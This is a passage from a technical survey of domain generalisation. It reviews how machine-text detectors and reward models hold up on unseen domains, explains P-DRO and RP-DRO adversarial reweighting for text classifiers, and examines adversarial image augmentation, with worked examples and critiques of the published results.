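The detector missed more machine text when the generator was unfamiliar, and it labelled 62% of human texts as machine-written when the genre was unfamiliar. It still ranked the texts rather well. Its AUROC, the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, was 0.93 on held-out domains, against 0.99 with everything in training. So the scores had mostly shifted together, and the old cut-off between "human" and "machine" was now in the wrong place. According to *MAGE*, using 0.1% of the data from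 the new domain largely fixed the problem, though this is domain adaptation.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, updated the benchmark with models such as Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2. Their own detector computes 284 features of a text, such as vocabulary variety and the frequency of each part of speech, and separates the two classes with a linear classifier. It uses no pretrained language model. They report macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and averages the results.

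| Held out | Baseline with matching training data | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|
| Text domain | 0.903 | 0.800 |
| Model family | 0.741 | 0.624 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.602 |

Here new generators lowered the score slightly more on average than new genres did, contrary to the result for Longformer in *MAGE*. The effect also varied widely between individual domains and families. Holding out ROCStories, a set of very short stories, lowered the score from 0.931 to 0.698, while holding out scientific abstracts raised it from 0.913 to 0.925. For OpenAI's models, the score rose from 0.555 to 0.610 when the training data contained only other families. Each baseline classifier was trained on a single domain or family, while each held-out classifier was trained on all the others. The held-out classifiers therefore had more varied data, which can outweigh the lack of examples from the domain or family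 being tested.

El Attar and colleagues also tested detectors on four datasets from outside the main collection, with machine texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Longformer's average recall, the last column in the table from *MAGE*, fell from 0.909 to 0.717. The linear classifier's fell only from 0.838 to 0.812, so it overtook Longformer on the new data. Their AUROC scores on the new data were almost equal, at 0.892 for Longformer and 0.883 for the linear classifier, which again points to a misplaced cut-off.

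Performance on unseen genres drops further when the test is stricter. Li and colleagues sort texts into four classes: human-written, machine-written, human-written then polished by a machine, and machine-written then disguised. They measure the share of each class that their detector, RACE, finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of the other texts. With all four genres in training, the average was 83.1%. With one genre held out, it was 76.3% for scientific papers, 59.7% for essays, 44.3% for news and 30.8% for creative writing. Because the 83.1% pools the genres, some of this spread may come from genres that were harder even when included in training. RACE beat two rival detectors on the pooled data by 3.4 and 5.8 points, but had no advantage over either on unseen creative writing.

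Other recent results mostly agree that a new generator is a smaller obstacle than a new genre, though they use different measures. *SenFlow* (2026), which labels single sentences, reports an average F1 of 0.868 on unseen generators within a familiar domain and 0.811 on unseen domains. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on Chinese text from seven models and found only a small performance gap on text from two others, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they held the generator fixed and changed the genre, transfer was very uneven, and detectors trained on answers to questions often transferred better than those trained on film reviews.

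On an outside collection of questions and answers, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of a small RoBERTa detector from 0.606 to 0.817 on text by ChatGPT, but only from 0.635 to 0.647 on text by the older text-davinci-003. The fine-tuning data already included text by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, so only text-davinci-003 was a new generator for the detector.

Detectors do worse on text from a new model partly because of that model's trivial habits. *SnapJudge* (2026) held out GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in turn and trained detectors for mathematical writing on fourteen other models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that reads LaTeX source, the code behind the typeset page, lost 11.0 points on proofs and 6.9 on prose. The SnapJudge detector lost 6.8 and 4.1. One suspected cause is that models put different symbols around formulas, and those differences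 disappear once the document is typeset.

### Reward models and toxicity filters

Developers of language models depend on reward models, which are classifiers that score another model's answers, usually as a substitute for human judgement during training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with half a point for ties, so guessing gives 50%. The definition requires preference data unseen in training. New pairs from familiar sources meet this requirement, so high accuracy does not necessarily show that a reward model works in new domains.

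The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, though few real answers look like that. Its report on implicit reward models, which derive a score from the probabilities of a language model trained on preferences, is more relevant. Their accuracy dropped by up to 7% on answers from a different language model.

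*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests new models and new tasks separately. Its reward model uses a record of an AI agent's steps to predict whether the agent will succeed. On agents running an unfamiliar language model, the mean AUROC was 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, against about 0.86 for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the reward model did no better than an encoder with no training for the task, and sometimes did worse. Adding more benchmarks to the training data did not help. Longformer showed a similar pattern in *MAGE*, where training on varied authors helped it with text by a new author, but training on varied subjects did not help it with a new subject.

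*RM-OPD* (2026) takes reward models that write out a judgement, trains them on three domains, and tests them on two others, chat and creative writing. Accuracy on chat was 59.4% before the training, 58.1% after ordinary training on the mixed domains, and 61.0% after training with the paper's method. On paired comparisons of creative writing, ordinary mixed training did better, with 67.7% against 65.0% for the paper's method. Differences this small, in opposite directions, are weak evidence that either method prepares a reward model for new kinds of text.

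In BOSS, a toxicity classifier fine-tuned on Civil Comments scored 87.2% on that dataset, 68.8% on ToxiGen (subtly toxic statements written by GPT-3), 63.8% on tweets with implicit hate, and 57.5% on AdvCivil. As with DynaSent, the selection favoured hard test sets, and AdvCivil is more an attack on the original domain than a new domain.

### Why a held-out domain is only a stand-in

A model may be used on a domain that nobody has thought to collect data from. El Attar and colleagues report held-out scores ranging from 0.658 for encyclopedia paragraphs to 0.925 for scientific abstracts, with a mean of 0.800. That mean would predict the score on an eleventh domain only if the domain resembled a random draw from the same pool, and future domains don't come from a pool of benchmark datasets.

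A held-out domain also shares many features with the training data. In *MAGE*, the same 27 language models wrote the machine texts in every domain, in response to the same few types of prompt. When ROCStories is held out, another collection of stories remains in the training data. Text from a truly new domain could differ in genre, generator and prompting method all at once.

A classifier's score on new texts depends on their difficulty as well as their novelty. When El Attar and colleagues kept only three measures of vocabulary richness, their classifier reached a macro F1 of about 0.78 on familiar domains and 0.89 on the four new datasets. The new texts were evidently easier to classify by vocabulary, so the lack of a drop on them does not show that the classifier is immune to domain shift.

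Datasets also become less novel when researchers use them repeatedly. With all 284 features, the score on the new datasets was 0.811, and removing four groups of features raised it to 0.899. But El Attar and colleagues ranked the groups by their effect on those same datasets, so the gain partly reflects knowledge of the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised this problem about tuning on the test domain. The choice of vocabulary richness is safer because it was also the most useful group on familiar data. In a stricter test, researchers would finalize the detector before collecting text from a genre and a generator that did not exist when its training ended.

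## A text classifier trained against a language-model adversary

*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) introduced P-DRO, which trains a classifier against an adversary. The adversary is a language model whose probabilities determine how much each real training example counts, and the classifier never trains on text the adversary generates. Michel later suggested having the adversary write new examples to cover unseen domains.

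The adversary is a small transformer modelled on GPT-2, with parameters ψ, that assigns a joint probability q_ψ(x, y) to a text x and its label y. The researchers put a label marker before each text, so the model predicts the label first and then the words. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles and then on the classifier's training data. They kept a frozen copy, q₀, to estimate how common each pair of text and label is in that data, while the other copy continues to train alongside the classifier. In DRO terms, the uncertainty set contains the distributions that such a language model can represent within a KL divergence κ of the training distribution p.

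### The two losses

The classifier lowers a weighted average of its losses on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ q_ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ) / q₀(xᵢ, yᵢ) ] ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The fraction in brackets is the weight. At the first step the two language models are identical, so every weight is 1 and the loss equals the ERM loss. If the adversary later gives a review twice the probability that the frozen copy gives it, that review counts double. In theory the denominator should be p, but p is unknown, so the frozen copy's probability replaces it.

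The adversary lowers a different loss on the same examples:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Z ] log q_ψ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the classifier's current loss on example i, and Z is the average of exp(ℓᵢ/τ), which the researchers estimate over several recent batches. Without the bracket, this would be ordinary language-model training on real text. The bracket gives more weight to examples the classifier handles badly, and the temperature τ sets how much more.

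Suppose there are three reviews and τ is 1:

| Review and label | Classifier's loss | exp(loss/τ) | Share of weight in the adversary's loss | Weight in the classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a moving film", positive | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 0.33 |
| "dull and lifeless", negative | 0.5 | 1.65 | 16.3% | 0.49 |
| "so, a delight", positive | 2.0 | 7.39 | 72.8% | 2.19 |

The last column assumes that the frozen copy gives all three reviews the same probability and that the adversary matches the shares exactly, which gives "so, a delight" a weight of 0.728 ÷ ⅓, or 2.19. The classifier's average loss then rises from 0.87 to 1.55, and "so, a delight" accounts for 94% of that loss instead of 77%. In practice, the adversary takes one small step for each step of the classifier, so the weights move only part of the way toward these values.

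Michel and colleagues mostly used a much more extreme temperature of 0.01. At that setting, the gap of 1.5 between the two higher losses makes one example's weight e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, times the other's, so "so, a delight" gets practically all the weight. The adversary's learning rate limits how quickly it can move toward such a target. Results were most sensitive to this learning rate and least sensitive to temperature. Temperatures of 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same robust accuracy on validation data, perhaps because the hardest examples already had nearly all the weight at 0.01.

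The exponential comes from the KL constraint. The researchers replaced the fixed limit κ with a penalty of τ times the divergence. Under that penalty, and with the frozen copy standing in for p, the worst distribution is

q*(x, y) ∝ p(x, y) exp(ℓ(x, y; θ)/τ)

Minimising KL(q_ψ‖q*) would bring the adversary close to q* directly, but it requires knowing p and averaging over the adversary's own distribution, which makes the gradients very noisy. Michel and colleagues instead minimised KL(q*‖q_ψ), which needs only real examples. They call this "a rather crude approximation", but it made training much more stable. They tested it on 10,000 points in a plane, drawn from two domains, one fifty times rarer than the other. Training on the original game diverged without a constraint. With a KL constraint, accuracy on the worse domain averaged 58.4% over ten runs (standard deviation 9.3 points). With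 the reversed divergence, it averaged 64.3% (standard deviation 1.3 points).

### Why the classifier does not train on sampled text

The DRO objective requires the expected loss under q_ψ, and the most direct way to estimate it is to sample reviews from the adversary and train the classifier on them. Michel and colleagues rejected this because the classifier would then learn only from these samples. If the adversary started badly, or later began to produce unrealistic pairs of text and label, the classifier would be trained on invalid examples, which could include "a delight from start to finish" labelled "negative". The danger is greater than with an ordinary generator because the adversary is trained to find examples with high loss, and a wrong label usually gives a good classifier a high loss.

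With weighting, every text and label comes from the dataset, so a poor adversary can assign bad weights but cannot create false examples.

### The film-review test

The researchers built a dataset called BiasedSST from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In both the training and validation data, they put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. This doesn't change the sentiment, but it predicts the label so well that a classifier can label most of these reviews correctly from it alone. The reviews form four groups, based on their label and whether they begin with "so ,". In the test data, half the reviews of each class begin with "so ,", so that every group is large enough to measure. The researchers reweight the average accuracy to match the training proportions.

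| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.15% | 95.09% |
| DRO over topics | 5.18% | 95.00% |
| DRO over a KL ball | 28.11% | 92.45% |
| P-DRO | 34.98% | 84.21% |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71% | 77.91% |

A rule based only on the presence of "so ," would have 95% average accuracy but 0% accuracy on two of the groups. ERM very nearly learned this rule.

The topic method, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), takes the worst case over mixtures of topics. In its original use, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, by 5.5 points when the training data mixed Yelp reviews with news and the test data was all reviews. It barely helped on BiasedSST, even though Michel and colleagues kept "so" in the topic model's vocabulary, which would normally exclude such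 a common word.

P-DRO gained 32.8 points of accuracy over ERM in the worst group but lost 10.9 on average. The KL ball, which weights each example by its loss alone, gained 26.0 points in the worst group and lost only 2.6 on average. P-DRO therefore scored 6.9 points higher than the KL ball in the worst group and 8.2 points lower on average. Its worst-group lead is uncertain, since that result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points over five runs. P-DRO's worst-group accuracy was also only 35%, which is worse than guessing between two possible answers.

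Part of the shortfall comes from deciding when to stop training. The checkpoint with the best average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of zero. P-DRO instead saves the adversaries as well, computes each checkpoint's weighted validation loss under every saved adversary, and chooses the checkpoint whose highest loss is smallest. It discards any adversary whose estimated KL divergence exceeds log 10, the value for an adversary that puts all its weight evenly on a tenth of the data. In the comparison of stopping rules, a version of this procedure that needs less computation reached 32.2% accuracy on the worst validation group. Using known groups to choose a checkpoint from the same training run reached 51.0%, so the run had produced a much better classifier that P-DRO had no way to identify.

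Another experiment replaced the transformer adversary with an LSTM, a smaller and older kind of network. The LSTM modeled film reviews far less well, with a perplexity of 227 against the transformer's 49.8. Worst-group accuracy was nevertheless higher than with the transformer, at 43.7%, and average accuracy was 86.6%. The spread between runs is too wide to conclude that weaker adversaries are better. But the result shows that an adversary can assign useful weights without being able to write well, so P-DRO's scores are weak evidence of the quality of the text its adversary would produce.

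### Toxic tweets

The two toxicity datasets are more realistic because nobody deliberately added the misleading pattern. Earlier research had found that toxic labels correlate with features of the English that minority groups use, and that classifiers amplify the correlation. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". FDCL18 has about 100,000, labeled "hateful", "abusive", "normal" or "spam". For the evaluation, Michel and colleagues sorted the tweets by label and by four varieties of English, which gave 12 groups for DWMW17 and 16 for FDCL18. An automatic classifier identified each tweet's variety of English, so the groups are approximate. The researchers combined groups with fewer than 100 test tweets into one.

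The table gives the results when only the last method had any information about the groups.

| Method | DWMW17 worst group | DWMW17 average | FDCL18 worst group | FDCL18 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.19% | 69.44% | 19.57% | 81.56% |
| DRO over topics | 45.26% | 61.68% | 16.48% | 80.49% |
| DRO over a KL ball | 54.13% | 70.54% | 17.54% | 81.20% |
| P-DRO | 69.06% | 69.69% | 30.25% | 79.91% |
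| Group DRO with known groups | 74.50% | 65.79% | 55.23% | 72.43% |

These figures support Michel and colleagues' claim that P-DRO had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods without group information. It also seems to have barely lowered average accuracy. But the DWMW17 averages are puzzling, because group DRO scored 74.50% on the worst group and 65.79% on average, and worst-group accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy over the same tweets. About 76% of the tweets in the dataset are labeled "offensive", so a filter that gave every tweet that label should beat every average in the column. The averages may weight the groups differently, or merging small groups may have affected the comparison, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The rise from 53.19% to 69.06% is still meaningful if the researchers computed both figures in the same way, but it is unclear how much average accuracy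 P-DRO lost on DWMW17.

FDCL18 has neither problem, though P-DRO's worst-group result there varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with group labels on the validation data only, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. On FDCL18, ERM rose to 34.07% and P-DRO to 47.61%. On DWMW17, ERM stayed at about 53% and P-DRO fell from 69.06% to 63.05%. Only the FDCL18 results support their conclusion that the labels make the models more robust, including those trained with ERM. Better information should not normally select a worse model, so some of P-DRO's original gain on DWMW17 may have been luck in the choice of checkpoint. On FDCL18, ERM with group labels for validation did better than P-DRO without them (34.07% against 30.25%), so labelling the groups in a validation set may help more than training an adversary.

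### Learning the weights directly

The classifier's loss uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the adversary does not have to be a language model at all. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced it with a second classifier-like network that gives each pair of text and label a score f. In a batch of n examples, the weights are

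rᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Scores of 0, 0 and 1, for example, give weights of 21%, 21% and 58%. The division is necessary because the adversary could otherwise raise the weighted loss simply by giving every example a larger weight. It also makes each weight depend on the rest of the batch, and in a batch of one the weight is always 1, as in ERM. Both networks then train on

Σᵢ rᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σᵢ rᵢ log rᵢ

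The classifier is trained to lower this quantity and the adversary to raise it, while the second term discourages very uneven weights. The method, RP-DRO, has one main setting to tune, τ, and does not need a model that can compute the probability of a whole text.

RP-DRO also outperformed the original P-DRO, with its transformer, on BiasedSST, reaching 50.7% worst-group accuracy and 86.6% average accuracy. On FDCL18, its worst-group accuracy was 53.5%, close to the 55.2% of group DRO with known groups, and its average accuracy was 76.6%. The gap was much larger on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where RP-DRO reached 55.8% in the worst group, compared with 89.2% with known groups and 40.3% for ERM.

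The size of the gain on BiasedSST is less certain than the main result suggests. In the main comparison, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 2.15%, and RP-DRO leads it by 49 points. In a separate experiment on batch size, Michel and colleagues report 33.0% for ERM and 44.2% for RP-DRO at the same batch size, a lead of 11 points. They do not explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different stopping rule. Their description of the dataset also attaches "so ," to positive reviews, which contradicts the 2021 paper, but the reviews listed in their appendix fit the 2021 version.

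After one pass through the training data, the ten validation reviews with the highest RP-DRO weights were all positive reviews beginning with "so,", a group that makes up only 2.5% of the data. The ten with the highest loss were a mixture, including "that's a cheat." and a description of an "absurdist comedy" with no clear sentiment. The rare group made up 26% of the tenth of the data with the highest RP-DRO weights, compared with 9% of the tenth with the highest loss. The adversary had learned a pattern in the errors, while ranking by loss mostly found reviews that were difficult for separate reasons.

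The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points for methods that weight by loss alone and by about 5 for RP-DRO. Mislabelled reviews have little in common, so a network that learns gradually learns to distinguish them slowly. In a small artificial task, training the adversary for more steps per classifier step lowered worst-group accuracy, and larger adversaries lowered it more.

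But the RP-DRO adversary cannot write a single word. The more successful version of the method has dropped the part that Michel's proposal needs.

### Sampling new text from the adversary

Michel describes his proposal in a single sentence, saying that strong P-DRO adversaries would "hallucinate unseen, yet difficult examples". A brief search found no published experiment that does this. In the closest work it found, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) sampled training text from a pretrained language model and kept the samples on which their target model did worst, but they did not fit the generator to that model's losses. For now, the main evidence about Michel's proposal is what the P-DRO losses imply.

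Samples from the adversary would presumably resemble hard training examples. On BiasedSST, a well-fitted adversary would write positive film reviews beginning with "so,". Most would be new sentences, which could be useful because a classifier can memorise a few rare examples with very high weights, and new variations would make that harder. However, the reviews would still come from a group already in the training data. Sampling would enlarge that rare group, but nothing in the method would lead an adversary trained on film reviews to write contracts.

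The KL constraint was supposed to rule that out anyway, by keeping the adversary inside the support of p. But the loss that Michel and colleagues actually minimise uses the reversed divergence, which only slightly penalises an adversary for moving 10% of its probability from film reviews to contracts. The loss would not reward this shift either, because it measures the classifier's errors only on real reviews. Any contracts the adversary wrote would therefore be left over from its earlier training or come from its errors as a language model, rather than being generated because they were hard to classify. In P-DRO the classifier would never see these contracts, and the shift would only give every real review 10% less weight.

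An adversary meant to leave the training data would therefore need a different objective. Its loss would have to include the classifier's performance on the adversary's own samples, as in later systems that reward a generator according to a learner's results. The limit would also have to be something broader than p. One possibility is to keep the adversary close to a general language model g, by maximising

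E_q ℓ(x, y; θ) − τ KL(q‖g)

The best distribution is then proportional to g(x, y) exp(ℓ(x, y; θ)/τ). If g gives contracts some probability, the adversary can raise that probability when the classifier has high loss on contracts. But it can do the same for recipes, code and anything else that a film-review classifier was never meant to handle. The classifier would also have to train on the adversary's samples, since there are no real examples to weight. This would bring back the noisy gradients and invalid examples that the 2021 design avoided.

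Getting the labels right is the hardest part. A P-DRO adversary predicts a label before generating the text, but its training favours high-loss examples, whose labels are the most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1% of the training examples are wrongly labelled and have a loss of 3, while the rest have a loss of 0.3. The wrongly labelled examples then make up 13% of the adversary's target distribution when τ is 1, and 69% when τ is 0.5. The noise experiment with RP-DRO suggests that a network trained gradually would not fully match this target. However, that experiment concerned the weights of real examples, and Michel and colleagues did not measure how often text sampled from a P-DRO adversary matches its label.

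The classifier cannot supply the labels instead, because its loss would be low on most samples if its own predictions were the labels, and the difficult examples would disappear. People could label the samples, at a cost. A stronger model could also label them, but then the classifier could learn only as much about the new domain as that model already knows. In some domains, the labels may not apply at all. A film review is positive or negative, but most contracts are neither, so a generator that has to begin each contract with one of those labels will produce a mislabeled example however well it writes.

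## Images perturbed by gradient ascent to make a harder domain

An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a classifier's loss. Gradient ascent repeatedly makes this calculation and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In adversarial data augmentation, Volpi and colleagues use it to turn training images into a "fictitious" domain on which the current classifier does badly. The method needs only one source domain, a setting later researchers call single domain generalisation.

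### Distance in the network's features

The training objective resembles DRO over a Wasserstein ball, but a penalty replaces the fixed radius:

min over θ of max over q of [ E_q ℓ(x, y; θ) − γ D_θ(q, p) ]

Here p is the source distribution, q is the fictitious one, and D_θ is a Wasserstein distance. The cost of moving one example is

c_θ = ½ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² if the label stays the same, and ∞ if it changes

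where g(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, which the final layer turns into a score for each class. For a single image x₀ with label y, the inner problem is to find the image x that maximises

ℓ(x, y; θ) − (γ/2) ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²

Measuring distance in features instead of pixels allows much larger visible changes. Suppose a 32 × 32 image shows a white 3 on black. Raising one colour channel by 0.5 in all 1,024 pixels gives a squared pixel distance of 256. Turning the 3 into an 8 might require changing 40 pixels from black to white, which raises all three channels by 1 in each pixel and gives a squared distance of 120. A pixel penalty would therefore be smaller for the change that makes the label wrong. If the network has learned to recognise digits by their strokes, the new background barely changes the features, so the feature penalty for it is close to zero.

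### Training and perturbing in turn

The algorithm alternates between the two halves of the objective:

1. Train the network for a fixed number of steps on the current dataset.
2. Draw images from the dataset and change each one by gradient ascent on the expression above, leaving the network as it is.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat for K rounds, then train on the enlarged dataset.

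In the digit experiments, each round had 100 training steps and 15 ascent steps per image. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds changed, so the fictitious data can drift further from the source.

The penalty γ controls how far an image moves in one round. For a one-dimensional example, let the features be a single number z, with positive values favouring the correct class, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−z)). An image starts at z = 2, where the loss is 0.13. The algorithm then looks for the maximum of

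log(1 + e^(−z)) − (γ/2)(z − 2)²

| γ | Best z | Distance moved | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | −8.0 | 10 | 8.0 |

For large γ, the image moves by roughly the slope of the loss divided by γ, which gives 0.12 when γ is 1. This approximation fails for small γ. When γ is 0.25, the image reaches the boundary between the classes, and when γ is 0.1, it is far on the wrong side. The algorithm keeps the original label in every case.

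A practitioner can't tune γ for an unseen domain, because the right value depends on how far that domain is from the training data. Volpi and colleagues therefore train seven models, with γ from 1 down to 10⁻⁶, and for each test image use the model with the most confident prediction. This heuristic may be unreliable on unfamiliar data. Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) note in *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* that current classifiers tend to be extremely confident even on such data.

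### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on four other digit datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail). The table gives accuracy for γ = 1 and four rounds.

| Target domain | ERM | Adversarial augmentation | Change in points |
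|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 33.5% | +5.2 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.4% | +3.6 |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.1% | +3.5 |
| USPS | 78.9% | 76.8% | −2.1 |

The method did not help on USPS with any of the 44 reported combinations of γ and K. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since training for the worst case moves the data away from nearby domains. On SYN, the method beat a domain adaptation method that had many unlabelled SYN images, but the adaptation method was clearly better on USPS.

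The choice of γ made little difference. After four rounds, accuracy on SVHN was 32.8% with γ = 10⁻⁶ and 34.0% with γ = 10⁴. Volpi and colleagues welcome this because nobody can tune γ properly, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that the images should barely move at γ = 10⁴.

The fixed number of ascent steps may be part of the reason. In the one-dimensional example, the maximum for γ = 0.01 is at about −98, but fifteen steps of size 1 only reach −4.1, close to the −4.6 they reach with no penalty. With γ above 2, steps of this size overshoot by more each time, so the penalty no longer holds the point in place. Steps in pixels behave differently from steps along z, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, the digit results are weak evidence that the feature distance plays the role the objective gives it.

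The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated driving scenes in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Each source domain was one place in one condition, such as a highway at night. The targets were two other places in five conditions each. The score, mean intersection over union, measures from 0 to 100 how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. Averaged over the ten targets, the published scores are as follows:

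| Source domain | ERM | Adversarial augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, night | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Highway, spring | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Highway, winter | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| New York-like city, night | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| New York-like city, spring | 20.2 | 17.9 |

The gains from night scenes make sense, since a network trained only on dark images can learn to depend on darkness. Training on the city in spring worsened the results on nine of the ten targets.

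The gains also depend on the baseline. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) repeated the comparison in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, with the highway in spring as the source. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 35.0 and adversarial augmentation 36.9. The gain had shrunk from 7.3 points to 1.8, and ordinary training did better than the augmented model had in 2018.

### Labels carried over, distances from the same network

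The infinite cost for changing a label applies only to the label stored with the image, and gradient ascent changes only the pixels. If it turned a 3 into an 8, the stored label would still be 3, the cost would stay finite, and the classifier would train on a mislabeled example. Volpi and colleagues rely on the feature distance to prevent this, citing earlier work in which distances between learned features usually matched differences in visual meaning. They do not report having people check the perturbed images.

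The method measures distance with the features of the network being trained, and those features may be poor. In the first round of the digit experiment, the network has trained for only 100 steps of 32 images each, or at most 3,200 digits. If it cannot yet distinguish the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8, adding that stroke to a 3 increases the distance only slightly.

The loss depends on the image only through its features, so adding a new background that leaves the features unchanged does not raise the loss. To raise it, gradient ascent must move the features towards those of another class, and the penalty only limits how far they move. Many different images can share the resulting features, and the objective does not distinguish between them. One might have a new background, another might be nearly identical to the original, and a third might show a different digit.

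Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested the same last-hidden-layer distance directly. They took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its features nearly matched those of the second. The adjusted photograph still looked like the first, so two images can be very close in features and show completely different things. An image can also look the same to a person after its features have changed a lot. This matters for augmentation too, since an almost invisible change may raise the loss without producing anything like a new domain.

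In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network's internal activity matched its activity for a natural image. They asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For all ten vision networks, people did little better than chance on images matched at the latest stages, although the networks still recognised them.

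This is strong evidence against treating feature distance as distance in meaning, but weaker evidence that adversarial augmentation produces wrong labels. The augmentation's gradient ascent starts from a real, correctly labelled image and takes few steps, so it may never reach such extreme cases. The search procedure also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used neural networks in place of human observers. The networks did poorly on gradient-made images matched to a standard network's late layers, but recognised images from a gradient-free search far more often.

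Distance might be better measured with other networks, since it would then depend less on the errors of the classifier being trained. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated their test on networks trained to resist small adversarial changes, matching the features of a photograph produced an image that resembled it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several networks at once can also give recognisable images, perhaps because networks are not all insensitive to the same changes.

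### Methods that move further from the source

Qiao and colleagues argue that the feature penalty keeps the new images too close to the source. Their method, M-ADA, adds a term that rewards distance in the input:

loss − α × (distance in features) + β × ‖x − V(x)‖²

V is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It has trained on source images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. A large error therefore suggests that an image has left the source domain. With this error term, the measured distance between the source and the augmented data rose from 0.032 to 0.078. M-ADA also tries out each update on the source images and measures the resulting loss on the augmented ones before making the final update.

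With MNIST as the source, average accuracy over the four digit targets was 49.3% for ERM, 54.6% for the 2018 method and 59.5% for M-ADA. Removing the reconstruction term lowered M-ADA's accuracy to 55.4%, while removing the feature penalty, which is meant to preserve the label, lowered it by less than one point, to 58.7%. Moving further helped only up to three augmented domains, after which accuracy fell. Qiao and colleagues chose the number of domains and β by accuracy, and if they measured it on the target domains, the comparison is biased in M-ADA's favor.

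On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog to small photographs, M-ADA reached 65.6% accuracy at the highest severity, compared with 58.3% for the 2018 method and 56.1% for ERM. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) later extended M-ADA with estimates of uncertainty.

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, chose a list of edits to colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness and combined three at a time, instead of changing pixels freely. One version of their method applies random combinations during training. Another uses an evolutionary search to find the combinations on which the current model performs worst, then adds those to the training procedure. They trained on the full set of 50,000 MNIST digits.

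| Target domain | ERM | 2018 method | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36.5% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 48.9% |
| MNIST-M | 59.0% | 59.5% | 75.1% | 81.6% |
| SYN | 47.7% | 48.2% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| USPS | 81.2% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 84.0% |

The 2018 method gained only 1.1 points on average over this better-trained baseline. Random edits gained 8.4 points, and searching for the worst case added another 4.7, so most of the improvement came from the list of edits. The list was in effect a guess about what kinds of change to expect, and it suited MNIST-M, where the backgrounds are in colour. It also protects the label, because a few changes of colour or contrast rarely turn one digit into another. Volpi and Murino rely on this and impose no explicit check.

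*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) describes AdvST, a later method that uses gradient ascent to adjust the settings of standard image edits so that the images become harder. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a penalty on feature distance but changes how the classifier learns. Its optimiser estimates how quickly a small change in the network's parameters grows during training, and lowers the learning rate when that growth increases.

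The methods were compared on PACS and on OfficeHome, which covers 65 kinds of object in four styles. Each method was trained on one style and tested on the other three.

| Method | PACS average | OfficeHome average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| 2018 method | 61.1% | 44.8% |
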